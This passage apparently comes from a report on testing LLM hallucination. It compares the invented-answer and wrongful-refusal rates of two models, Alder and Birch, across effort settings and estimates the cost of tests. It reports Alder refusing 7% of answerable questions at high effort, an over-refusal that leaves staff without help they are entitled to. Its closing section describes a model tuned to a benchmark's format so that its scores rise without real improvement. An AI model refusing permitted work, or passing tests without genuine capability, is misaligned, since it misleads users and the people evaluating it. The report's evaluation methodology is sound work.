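Based on the full report, a company that leaves both models at their defaults should pick Birch, which invents an answer to about 6 in 100 questions about missing information, compared with about 9 in 100 for Alder. A company willing to set the effort to high and pay for the extra reasoning will get fewer invented answers from Alder, but at that setting Alder also refuses 7% of the questions it should answer. If the report gave only the lowest rates, 3.2% for Alder and 4.7% for Birch, a buyer would pick Alder in both cases.

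Suppose the company's staff ask 20,000 questions a month, and 2,000 of them are about something the documents don't contain.

| Per month | Invented answers | Ordinary questions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, medium effort | 176 | 360 |
| Alder, high effort | 72 | 1,260 |
| Birch, medium effort | 120 | 540 |
| Birch, high effort | 104 | 540 |

Choosing Alder at high effort over Birch at its default would prevent 48 invented answers a month but cause 720 more refusals. A law firm might accept that because an invented contract clause could be expensive, but a help desk probably wouldn't. Alder's hallucination rate also varies widely across settings, which is a risk for any company that can't control them. Someone who turned reasoning off to save money would raise the rate to about 14%.

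### The cost of a full grid

Few testers can afford all this testing. Roig's study used 4,264 runs and 172 billion tokens and still left many combinations untested. At his average number of tokens per run, testing all 72 pairs of model and document length at all 12 settings would have taken 6,912 runs and about 247 billion tokens.

An equal grid doesn't have to be that large, though. Four temperatures on two platforms for every pair would have taken 4,608 runs but only about 165 billion tokens, slightly fewer than he used, because fewer of the runs would have been at 200K. This assumes that every model works on both platforms, which was not true of the Llama 4 models in his earlier study. Even so, the number of tries was uneven partly because of how he divided his computing time, and not only because his budget was limited.

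Testers can also get a more precise rate for about the same money by replacing repeats with new questions. Asking 126 questions eight times each costs about as much as asking 1,008 different questions once. For a model that always fabricates on 6% of questions and never on the rest, the first plan gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points and the second 0.7. Repeating perhaps a hundred of the questions would still show how consistent the model is, which the Princeton researchers want to know.

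A tester with very little money can leave out the best case. One default setting, fully described and tested on many questions, is enough for a fair comparison between models. The second through fifth items in the minimum report are needed only when someone has run a sweep. The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, but testing a single setting fixed in advance seems a safer way to save money than running a partial sweep and reporting only the lowest rate.

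### Closed services

A tester can't fill in every item for a closed service. The report should mark the missing items as unavailable, because a blank could mean either that the tester had no control over the setting or that nobody wrote it down.

The default rate is unaffected, because a tester can measure what customers get without knowing how the company produces it. The best-case rate is affected more, because if a service ignores the temperature setting, as some Gemini models do, a whole temperature sweep counts as one try. A tester can check for this by sending the same probes repeatedly at the lowest and highest temperatures. If the answers vary equally at both, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

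A company may also change its service during a test. The International Network warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and advises comparing early results with published ones and investigating large differences. Running a small fixed set of probes at the start and end of the test would catch large changes but miss small ones, which is another reason to print the dates.

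### Tuning to the benchmark

A developer that chooses its model's default settings to do well in rankings may also reduce fabrication for its customers, but the improvement may apply only to questions the developer has already seen.

One defence is to keep the test questions secret. In *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, Kelley (2026) reported in July that the institute would grade models on exclusive data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the program will begin with vision language models, which take images as well as text. The same approach would work for a hallucination test, though this program isn't one. RIKER could come close without a government program by using new documents and probes for each round of testing.

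Even when a benchmark uses new questions, a maker can still train a model on questions of the same kind. Anyone who knows how RIKER generates its leases and staff evaluations could train a model on thousands of similar documents, and the model might learn to recognise a missing tenant without getting better at admitting ignorance about anything else. Testing the model at the same default settings on a second benchmark with very different documents would help to expose this, because a model that had only learned the format would probably do well on the first benchmark and no better than before on the second.
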